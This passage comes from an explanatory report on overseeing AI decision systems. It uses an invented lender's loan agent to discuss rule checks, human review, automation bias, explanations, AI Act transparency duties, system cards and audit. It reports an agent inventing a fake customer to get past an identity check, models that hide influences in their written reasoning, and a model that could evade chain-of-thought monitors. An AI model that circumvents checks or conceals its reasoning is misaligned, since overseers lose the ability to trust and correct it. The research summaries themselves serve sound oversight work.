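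Even a correct block can leave the task unfinished. Sah and colleagues used a model to check the actions that agents proposed in airline and retail tasks. In one setting, the model intercepted 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents rarely found a permitted way to finish. One agent invented a customer called John Doe to get past an identity check. In all but one setting, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Supervision also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed.

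These results look much worse than those for the fixed airline rules, but the studies used different models and definitions of a violation, so the type of rule may not explain the whole difference. Sah and colleagues tested two small models, each of which checked its own proposals. In a study by He and colleagues, agents completed more tasks when a block came with a verified plan for what to do instead. A rejection should at least state its reason and, where possible, a permitted next step.

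A hold avoids much of this problem because a person finishes the case. If reviewers reverse the agent's refusal in 15% of the lender's 1,000 monthly holds, the other 850 holds were unnecessary in hindsight, but each only delayed a decision and took some staff time. If the rule blocked borderline refusals outright, the agent could only approve those applications.

### Conflicts between rules

Two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose the lender also has a rule that sends every applicant a decision by the tenth day. If a borderline refusal is still waiting for review on that day, the deadline requires the lender to send the letter while the hold forbids it. Giving the deadline priority would send out refusals unreviewed just when reviewers are busiest, but giving the hold priority leaves the applicant without an answer. The lender should give the hold priority and send the applicant a notice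 of the delay. It should also alert a manager on the eighth day so that the conflict seldom arises.

Systems settle conflicts in different ways. Reddy and colleagues run their rules in a fixed order, and the first rule to reject an action determines the reason the agent receives. In Claude Code, the user's permission rules normally apply before the classifier, but auto mode sets aside any rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic has also added "hard deny" rules, which the classifier is designed to enforce even when a user asks for the blocked action.

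Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies into one, the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 20 policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That could be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also assumes the violations are independent, but similar policies often react to the same fact. The scores may not be true probabilities, since the company's current product treats them as measures of severity because it lacks the data to calibrate them.

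They recommend running a new rule in flag-only mode first, to record what it would have done without affecting anything. In this trial, the lender might find that a range of 55 to 59 would hold 1,700 refusals a month, 57 to 59 would hold 1,000, and 59 alone 300. Before any applicant has to wait, it could compare these numbers with how many cases its reviewers have time to read, and see which other rules the same applications trigger.

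## Adding human approval and review

Once the hypothetical lender's rule holds a borderline refusal for review, the outcome depends on the reviewer. Adding human review to a running system is easy, because it takes little more than a queue and someone to work through it, but making sure that the review catches mistakes is much harder.

### When the person steps in

Human approval before each action gives the most protection, because a mistake caught at that point harms nobody. It suits actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, but it fails when there are too many to review carefully. At six minutes each, approving all 50,000 monthly applications would take 5,000 hours, the full-time work of about 33 people. If the lender assigned only five people, they would have less than a minute for each application.

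Reviewing a sample afterwards costs less and delays nobody. A random sample also includes cases that no rule would have flagged as doubtful. But by then the letters have gone out, and a sample will probably miss a rare error. If the agent uses the wrong person's credit report in 20 of 50,000 applications, a random sample of 500 has about a four in five chance of including none of them. Sampling is therefore better for discovering common faults than for finding the people a rare fault has harmed.

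In live supervision, a person watches the system as it works and can stop it. This works best against faults that spread quickly and show up in totals, such as a refusal rate that doubles within an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this kind of supervision scales well but detects harm to individuals late. Live supervision also requires attention that people can't sustain. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the case to show that operators may not be ready to take over suddenly. The lender would do better to set alarms on its refusal rate and name someone who must respond to them than to have staff watch decisions continuously.

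An appeal lets the affected person ask for a human decision. Applicants can appeal any case, whether or not a rule or a sample selected it for review, and they often know facts that the agent missed. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many of them lack the means or the knowledge to appeal, and redress can be slow. If the lender wrongly refused 190 people outside the hold and one in ten appealed, nobody would review the other 171 refusals.

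The lender can combine all four. In July 2026 it has only the first, and only for 2% of applications.

### Oversight in systems already in use

In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and worked with them to diagram each system. They sorted the systems by how much a person can affect the final output.

| Level | What a person can do | Systems | Example |
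|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing that changes the final output | 4 | A tool that gives people over 65 a physical risk report, based on a video of their exercises |
| Conditionally autonomous | Decide the cases that the system may not decide alone | 4 | An insurance tool that denies simple claims when its confidence is high and sends the rest to an analyst |
| Human-approved | Accept or reject the output, or change the input and try again | 5 | A credit tool that makes recommendations to loan officers, with the number of officers depending on factors such as the size of the loan |
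| Human-led with AI assistance | Use the output as one part of a larger piece of work | 7 | A tool that flags anomalies in CT scans for radiologists |

The loan agent is conditionally autonomous and most resembles the insurance tool. Both issue refusals without review when the system is confident and send uncertain ones to human reviewers. This protects customers only if the system is rarely both confident and wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, concludes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Its experiment tested one model on one task and didn't observe any reviewers, so it supports the point but doesn't measure the effect.

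A process can involve a person and still produce a result that nobody reviews. In the exercise tool, a physiotherapist checks the moving skeleton that one model draws from the video, and can ask for a new recording. Nobody reviews the risk report that a second model then writes. An auditor should therefore ask exactly which output the person sees.

Most of the practitioners could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, and some said they had no specific AI governance in place when they built their systems. The researchers recruited the practitioners largely through their own networks and could not verify the practitioners' answers. The researchers draw no conclusions about whether the oversight works.

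### What Article 14(4) expects of a reviewer

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases the list from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act and applies it to the lender.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent misreads irregular incomes, and see whether refusals have risen this week |
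| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Practise on real cases that the agent got wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 58 is not a 58% chance of repayment |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Approve the loan without asking a manager |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt all new refusal letters |

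A queue of held cases can satisfy point (d) and still fail point (e). Suppose a reviewer notices that the agent is misreading every self-employed applicant's income. She can correct the cases in her queue, but unless she can stop the agent, it will keep refusing other applicants whose cases never reach her.

The provider must make these things possible through measures it identified before launch. Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Formal authority doesn't ensure that staff can use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. An auditor who looked only at the software would have found that advisers could override it, but would have missed the obstacles that EDPS reports: heavy workloads,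 insufficient training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Targets can have the same effect as a prohibition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. EDPS therefore adopts the condition, absent from Article 14(4), that reviewers' intentions must fit their role. For example, a loan officer with a bonus for low default rates has a reason to confirm refusals, because the figures don't record a loss when a good customer is wrongly turned away.

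### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its output too little. Green describes two resulting errors. In a commission error, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, such as by confirming a refusal when a payslip in the file shows a higher income than the agent used. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no warning, such as by overlooking a forged payslip that the agent didn't flag. Experts make these errors too, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Point (b) of Article 14(4) relies on awareness of the bias, so it is a weak protection by itself.

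Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when Claude Code repeatedly asks for permission to run commands or change files, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that people examine a few large proposals more carefully than many small ones. The comparison is imperfect, because users can reject a plan for reasons other than safety. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission requests.

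To measure how much people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The exact percentage may not apply elsewhere, but the decline within a session is a concern for anyone designing a review queue.

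Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

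### Experiments on people reviewing recommendations

In the largest experiment close to the lender's situation, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

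The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality, while the generic AI used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals who received advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI.

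The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals favoured women when deciding alone, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's good advice and still be influenced by its bias. The professionals had only a few euros at stake and saw only a short list of each applicant's characteristics, so a loan officer with a full file might do better.

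Medical experiments have found more deference to AI. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them.

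The evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, includes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone. In a third, some judges outperformed the algorithm. Average results can therefore obscure the fact that some reviewers improve decisions considerably while others make them worse.

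AI assistance can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers judged each legal requirement separately, such as proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time per requirement fell by over 25%. The lender could similarly split the question of whether the refusal is right into smaller ones, such as whether the credit report belongs to the applicant and whether the agent's income figure matches the tax return.

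Another promising method Green mentions is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. This would not work on its own at the lender, because the queue contains only refusals, so reviewers know the agent's decision before they open a case. The lender would have to mix in some applications that the agent would approve, such as 100 a month that scored just above the cut-off. Reviewing these 100 would add ten hours' work and could also reveal wrong approvals.

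### Whether oversight legitimises bad systems

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't do what the policies require of them. Second, as a result, policies based on the assumption that oversight works make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, and they shift the blame for harm from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

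Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. He proposes that before a public agency adopts any algorithm, it should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review.

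The argument also applies to the private lender. After July 2026, it can truthfully say that a person reviews doubtful refusals. But if it refuses 20,000 applications a month, 19,000 refusals still go out unreviewed, and the reassurance may make fixing how the agent reads income seem less urgent.

The best reply is that oversight works in some settings and fails in others, so organisations should test it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* takes this position, although an experiment by the same authors found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations. The article cites British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Green cites a similar case in the United States and accepts that better design could bring some improvement. The relevant comparison is also different for a system already in service. If the lender abolished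 its review desk, the agent would keep running, and applicants whose refusals the reviewers now reverse would stay refused.

Human review may also serve purposes that error rates don't measure. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in judgments on airline passenger data and on the credit scores of the German company Schufa. A case study by HIIG, a German research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

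This reply addresses the first flaw Green identifies better than the second. He argues that even ideal reviewers would not justify a system that is unjust when it works accurately, and that their success would make the system harder to challenge. A lender can reduce this danger by treating every reversal as a possible fault in the agent, and by not describing the hold as a general check on refusals.

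### The reviewers' workload

Reviewing 1,000 held cases a month at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If 40 of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of them, they correct 28 and miss 12. Each correction therefore takes about three and a half hours of review.

The reviewers never see errors in the other 49,000 cases. If only 1% of the 19,000 refusals outside the hold are wrong, that adds 190 wrongful refusals, nearly five times the 40 in the queue. The lender would then wrongly refuse 230 people a month and correct 28 of those decisions, or 12%. Even if reviewers caught every error in the queue, this would rise only to 17%.

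*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar limit when it simulated checks on US food benefits. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met a target for payment errors, even with reviewers correcting every real error they saw. When ordinary review of other cases also continued, 24 met the target, even with reviewers correcting only 60% of the flagged errors. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they illustrate why reviewers shouldn't work only on cases the software selects.

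The lender could send reviewers 200 randomly chosen refusals from outside the hold each month, before the letters go out. This would take 20 hours and, based on the figures above, correct only one or two errors. Reviewing held cases for the same time would correct five or six. The random cases are still worth including because they are the lender's only regular evidence about the refusals that the hold misses.

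Having a second person review every held case adds work and may catch fewer extra errors than expected, because two checks often miss the same things. The AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it in some uses of remote biometric identification. Two loan officers who each independently caught 70% of errors would together miss 9%, or between three and four of the 40, and the second review would take another 100 hours. In Anthropic's experiment, though, the testers' mistakes overlapped with the software's. The automatic check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, when they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The mistakes of two people looking at the same screen may overlap as much.

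A small increase in volume can also create a backlog. If the rule starts to hold 1,100 cases a month and the desk can review 1,000, 600 applicants are waiting after six months. A manager could clear the backlog by cutting the time per case from six minutes to five, but the queue's statistics would not show whether reviewers then miss more errors. The lender should set a minimum time per case and decide in advance who will help when the queue grows. Because attention declines over a session, splitting the work into short periods among several people would also be safer than giving one person five hours of it a day.

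### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The share of cases that reviewers approve is a poor measure of how well they review. For example, two reviewers could each handle 1,000 refusals held for review, 40 of them wrong, and each reverse 28, so that both approve 97.2%. One might reverse 28 of the wrong refusals, while the other picks 28 at random and reverses only about one wrong refusal.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
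|---|---|---|
| Refusals confirmed | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 28 | 1 |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 12 | 39 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 0 | 27 |

Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, so more disagreement doesn't prove better review. Similarly, Claude Code's 97% approval rate would be reassuring if users had rejected exactly the requests that deserved rejection. Only a test with a planted command showed that most people would approve something dangerous.

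The lender can test its reviewers with planted errors, as it does its log search. Staff choose old applications that experienced officers agree the lender should have approved. They attach to each a refusal based on a realistic mistake, such as counting only half of a self-employed applicant's income, and put the cases into the ordinary queue. If reviewers reverse 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The test takes five hours of reviewing time a month. Staff must block any letter or payment that would result from the planted cases.

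The queue should also include old refusals that the experts consider correct. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. The planted mistakes should vary, because someone who always notices a wrong name on a credit report may rarely notice that a document is missing.

Reviewers should know that the lender plants test cases in the queue, but not which cases they are. Planted cases should be rare enough that reviewers don't start working as if they were being tested, which would raise their catch rate above its usual level. The results are more useful for finding faults in the process than for ranking staff, because each person sees too few planted cases for a fair comparison. If the catch rate falls late in the afternoon, for example, the lender should change the shifts.

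Dividing the number of correct reversals by the catch rate, as in the log search, also gives an estimate of the real errors in the queue. With a catch rate of 70%, 28 correct reversals suggest about 40 wrong refusals. A second officer has to confirm that the 28 reversals were right before they are used in the estimate.

Planted errors can also help the lender decide how long reviewers should spend on each case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs containing planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The paper says its test is not direct evidence about people, but the lender can run the same kind of test on its staff. Suppose the staff caught 50% of planted errors at three minutes a case, 70% at six and 80% at twelve. Going from six minutes to twelve would take another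 100 hours a month and correct four more refusals. Using those hours to review 1,000 more refusals from outside the hold, at six minutes each, would correct about seven, even if only 1% of them were wrong.

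## Notices, explanations and published reports

Most people refused by the hypothetical lender's agent will never see its log or meet a reviewer, so they know only what the lender tells them. Transparency features can show people that they are dealing with AI, why it decided against them, or how well it did in tests. These features mostly affect how people respond and leave the system's decisions unchanged.

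| Feature | Who learns from it | What it discloses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | The user | That the other party is an AI system | How far the user trusts it, and whether they ask for a person |
| Displayed reasoning | The user, such as the lender's reviewer | Text the model wrote before its answer | What the reviewer checks |
| Statement of reasons | The person affected | The supposed cause of a decision | Whether the person corrects a fact, appeals or gives up |
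| Content mark | Anyone who comes across the content | That AI generated or altered it | The output file, but not its message |
| System card or risk report | The public | A developer's tests and the known risks | Whether customers and regulators accept the system |

### Telling users that they are dealing with AI

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, points out that it covers systems of any age, so the provider of a chatbot launched in 2023 had to add a notice if the chatbot lacked one.

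The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe what counts as a notice. An opening message, a plain label near the text box or a spoken statement at the start of a call will do. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant", a watermark that users can't see, or a general line such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users are more easily misled, as in financial advice and complaints handling. It also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often, much as Claude Code's users stopped reading permission requests.

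An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Providers can't always predict when an agent will deal with a person, since a sales clerk may take over from a supplier's software halfway through a negotiation. When they can't, they must build the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

The invented lender needs a notice if its agent answers applicants' questions in a chat. For letters, the guidelines exempt AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but not text that a person merely could have reviewed. The 1,000 held refusals might therefore be exempt, but the 19,000 sent without review would not be. The lender would do best to put the notice in every letter. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to tell people that such a system makes or supports decisions about them, and one notice can cover both duties.

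### What a model's written reasoning reveals

The lender's reviewers may also see the model's chain of thought, the text it wrote before giving its answer. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its decision. Suppliers differ in how much of it they give customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that suppliers offer while a model runs, recorded in May that Anthropic's interface could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and that it returned nothing by default for some of Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI supplied only summaries.

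Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by introducing something that could influence the answer and checking whether the model acknowledges it in its reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

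The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a hint's influence 79.4% of the time when it came from an answer key that someone had obtained without permission, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. If this carries over to lending, a note in the file that an earlier run refused the applicant could sway the agent without appearing in its reasoning.

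These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any of a list of telltale phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other models. It gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hints. Reasoning can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's view determined the answer.

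Chen and colleagues, whose method Young adapted, had reported much lower rates in 2025, with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader and the model may have changed in between, so the higher figure is not good evidence of progress.

By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender's letter to an applicant corresponds to the final answer, so it may omit an influence that the lender's staff could have found in the reasoning.

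*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Otherwise, the model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes mathematics problems in which a model made a mistake in its written steps but still gave the right answer, so it must have corrected the mistake outside the text.

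Planted hints mainly reveal one failure, in which the model builds a justification around an answer it has already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two more. The written reasoning may help the model compute without describing the computation, which researchers test by altering the text to see whether performance drops. Or the exact choice of words may carry hidden information, in which case rewording the text should make the answers worse. Davies and Bearman also cite some evidence in favour of models' explanations, a test of 18 models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that such explanations help to predict what a model will do. The lender's reviewers can reasonably use written reasoning to decide which parts of a file to check, provided that they then check those parts.

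### Giving a refused applicant a reason

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They usually can't see the model's reasoning or, in a loan decision, the lender's records.

Suppose a self-employed designer applies to the invented lender for €10,000. Her tax return shows an income of €2,800 a month, and she owes €6,000 on a car. The agent's income calculation counts only half of her income, and the agent refuses her with a score of 41. The lender could give her any of these facts as the reason.

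| Reason in the letter | Quality | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "We counted your income as €1,400 a month, which is too low for this loan." | Usable | See the mistake, send her tax return and ask for a new decision |
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Vague | Very little, because she can't tell which fact to check |
| "Your existing debts are too high." | False | Pay off the car, apply again and probably face another refusal |

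A false reason in a lender's refusal letter may do more harm than a vague one. If it is specific and refers to a real debt, nobody could spot it by reading the letter, because lenders do refuse people over their debts. A language model that has to explain a decision generates text that fits the facts it was given. It doesn't look up the cause in a record of its own computation, so it may give a reason that could have justified the refusal instead of the one that produced it.

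Staff can expose a false reason by changing one fact at a time and running the application again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

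The lender can test the designer's refusal in the same way, on a copy of the agent that can't send letters or change the loan database. In this invented test, staff run each version 30 times.

| Version of the application | Refusals |
|---|---|
| As the agent saw it, with an income of €1,400 and a debt of €6,000 | 30 of 30 |
| Debt removed | 29 of 30 |
| Income corrected to €2,800 | 2 of 30 |

Removing her debts made almost no difference, so the explanation in the letter, that she was refused because of her debts, is wrong. Correcting her income reversed nearly every refusal. Staff also need to run the unchanged version, because if the agent refused it only half the time, they would have to compare the other results with that rate. Changing one fact at a time can also miss a real cause. If her income and her debts were each enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone would not reverse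 it, and staff would discover this only by changing both.

This takes 90 runs per refusal, so testing all 20,000 monthly refusals would take 1.8 million runs, 36 times the agent's normal work. The lender could instead test every reason an applicant disputes and a random sample of the rest. Testing 100 refusals a month would take 9,000 runs.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for an easier way to identify causes than editing and rerunning the model, and mostly didn't find one. They gave a second model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity, but it predicted which edits would change the first model's behaviour no better than it did with the transcript alone. Training a model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour did help, even in settings absent from its training, but anyone who can rerun the model can make the edit and see the result. The researchers caution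 that the explanations their own system wrote were often compelling and probably wrong in part, so they trusted only the results of the reruns.

The lender can avoid this uncertainty where ordinary software makes the decision. If a fixed rule refuses everyone below a minimum income, the rule is the cause of the refusal, and software can copy the rule and the applicant's income into the letter. Young describes research that extends the idea to language models by having the model translate the question into a program, which is then run to get the answer. This would suit an affordability calculation but not an open-ended judgement about whether a business is likely to survive.

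### Saving the reason with the decision

Staff can rerun a refusal properly only if they can recreate the application as the agent received it. Morgan (2026) proposes saving an explanation at the moment of each decision, together with the model version, the input and the policies in force. Comparing these explanations over time could also reveal a change in the system. If the share of the lender's refusals citing "income too low" rose from 20% to 40% in a week, the lender should investigate. Morgan has not tested this design.

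A reason saved when the decision is made is better evidence than one written after a complaint, because the lender can't shape it to suit the dispute. The saved reason may still be false. If the agent gave the designer's debts as its reason at 10:02 on 14 August, a tamper-evident log would prove only that it produced those words at that time. The saved context is more useful than the saved explanation because staff can change a fact in it and run the case again, although the original run may have differed from the rerun.

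If the lender refused an applicant in March, before it began recording reasons, it should tell the applicant that it has no record of the reason and have a person make a new decision.

### Marking content that AI generated

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires some AI systems to be retrofitted after deployment. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market or in service by then had until 2 December 2026, which the law firm Ropes & Gray identifies as the only extension in Article 50. Unlike older high-risk systems, they did not get an open-ended exemption. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

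Providers don't have to mark content that entered circulation before 2 August, although the law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission recommends doing so where feasible.

Providers can start marking content from a running system without retraining the model. The Commission allows them to build the marking into the model, apply it during generation, or add it afterwards. They may use a marking system from their model supplier or another company, but they remain responsible for the result.

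The simplest mark is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, but it disappears when somebody takes a screenshot. A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. It can survive copying, though a short text has little room for one. The Commission's voluntary code of practice generally requires providers to combine several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, signatories also agree to keep existing metadata marks in material their systems transform, where feasible, and to forbid users from removing such marks.

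The provider must also offer a way to detect the marks. A detector that looks for marks can't recognise AI output that has none, so an unmarked picture may come from a camera, from an older generator that never added marks, or from a generator whose mark someone removed. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

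The marking duty probably covers the hypothetical lender's letters if the model composes the text. In that case, the lender would have had until 2 December to add the mark, because the agent was in service before August. If ordinary software inserts figures into a fixed letter, there is probably nothing to mark. The guidelines exempt the model's written reasoning because it is an intermediate step. Marking a letter does not ensure that the reason it gives the designer is true.

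### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and known risks. The lender can use system cards to choose a model, but they don't cover the loan agent that the lender builds on that model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted by Davies and Bearman. This means that monitors catch less by reading the model's reasoning. Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, and it can control what it writes better than its predecessors could. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI concludes that such models could evade its monitors. This conclusion rests largely on tests that instructed the model to try, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. If the lender moved its agent to Astra,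 it would have good reason to rely less on displayed reasoning.

The disclosure informed people but didn't stop the release. A US senator pressed OpenAI's chief executive about the model, and Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September and listed the changes, including a fuller warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Customers can use a dated list like this to check what the company had disclosed when they chose the model.

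Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five things about written reasoning:

- whether qualified outsiders can read it in full and check the relevant parts of the model's design
- how readable it is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it

One comparison looked at what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on five topics by mid-October 2026. None of the companies covered all five, although at least one had reported on each topic. The companies also use different tests and measures, so a customer can't reliably compare two suppliers by their cards. Most of the figures come from the developers' own evaluations, which outsiders can rarely repeat without access to the models' full reasoning.

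The invented lender could publish its own report, with statements such as "In October, reviewers checked 1,000 of our 20,000 refusals and reversed 28".

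## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

If the invented lender reports that its reviewers reversed 28 of 1,000 refusals, readers have only the lender's word until someone independent checks the figure. Four kinds of auditor could do so.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Criteria | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Works for the company but reports to its board | In principle, everything | The company's policies, and the laws and standards that apply to it | The board's authority over staff |
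| Certification body | Outside firm, usually paid by the company it certifies | Documents, interviews and samples within the certificate's scope | A published standard | None, but it can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Independent assessor | Outside organisation, with terms that vary by contract | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company's own claims, or questions the assessor chooses | None, but it can publish or walk away |
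| Regulator | Public authority | Whatever the law entitles it to see | The law | Orders and fines |

Outsiders often have the least trust in the auditor with the widest access. For example, a lender's internal auditor may be able to open any of its files but depends on the lender for a salary. An outside assessor, who doesn't depend on the lender for a salary, may see only some of the files.

### Internal audit at three levels

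Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers who run those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal auditors' work at AI developers into three levels. The levels also fit a company that only deploys AI.

| Level | Question at the invented lender | How fast the answer goes stale | What the audit can't show |
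|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model read irregular incomes correctly? | Fast, because models, prompts and methods of attack keep changing | Whether the log and the hold work |
| System | Does the rule hold every borderline refusal, and does the log record it? | At a medium rate, because logging and access controls change less often than models | How often the model makes the mistakes that these controls should catch |
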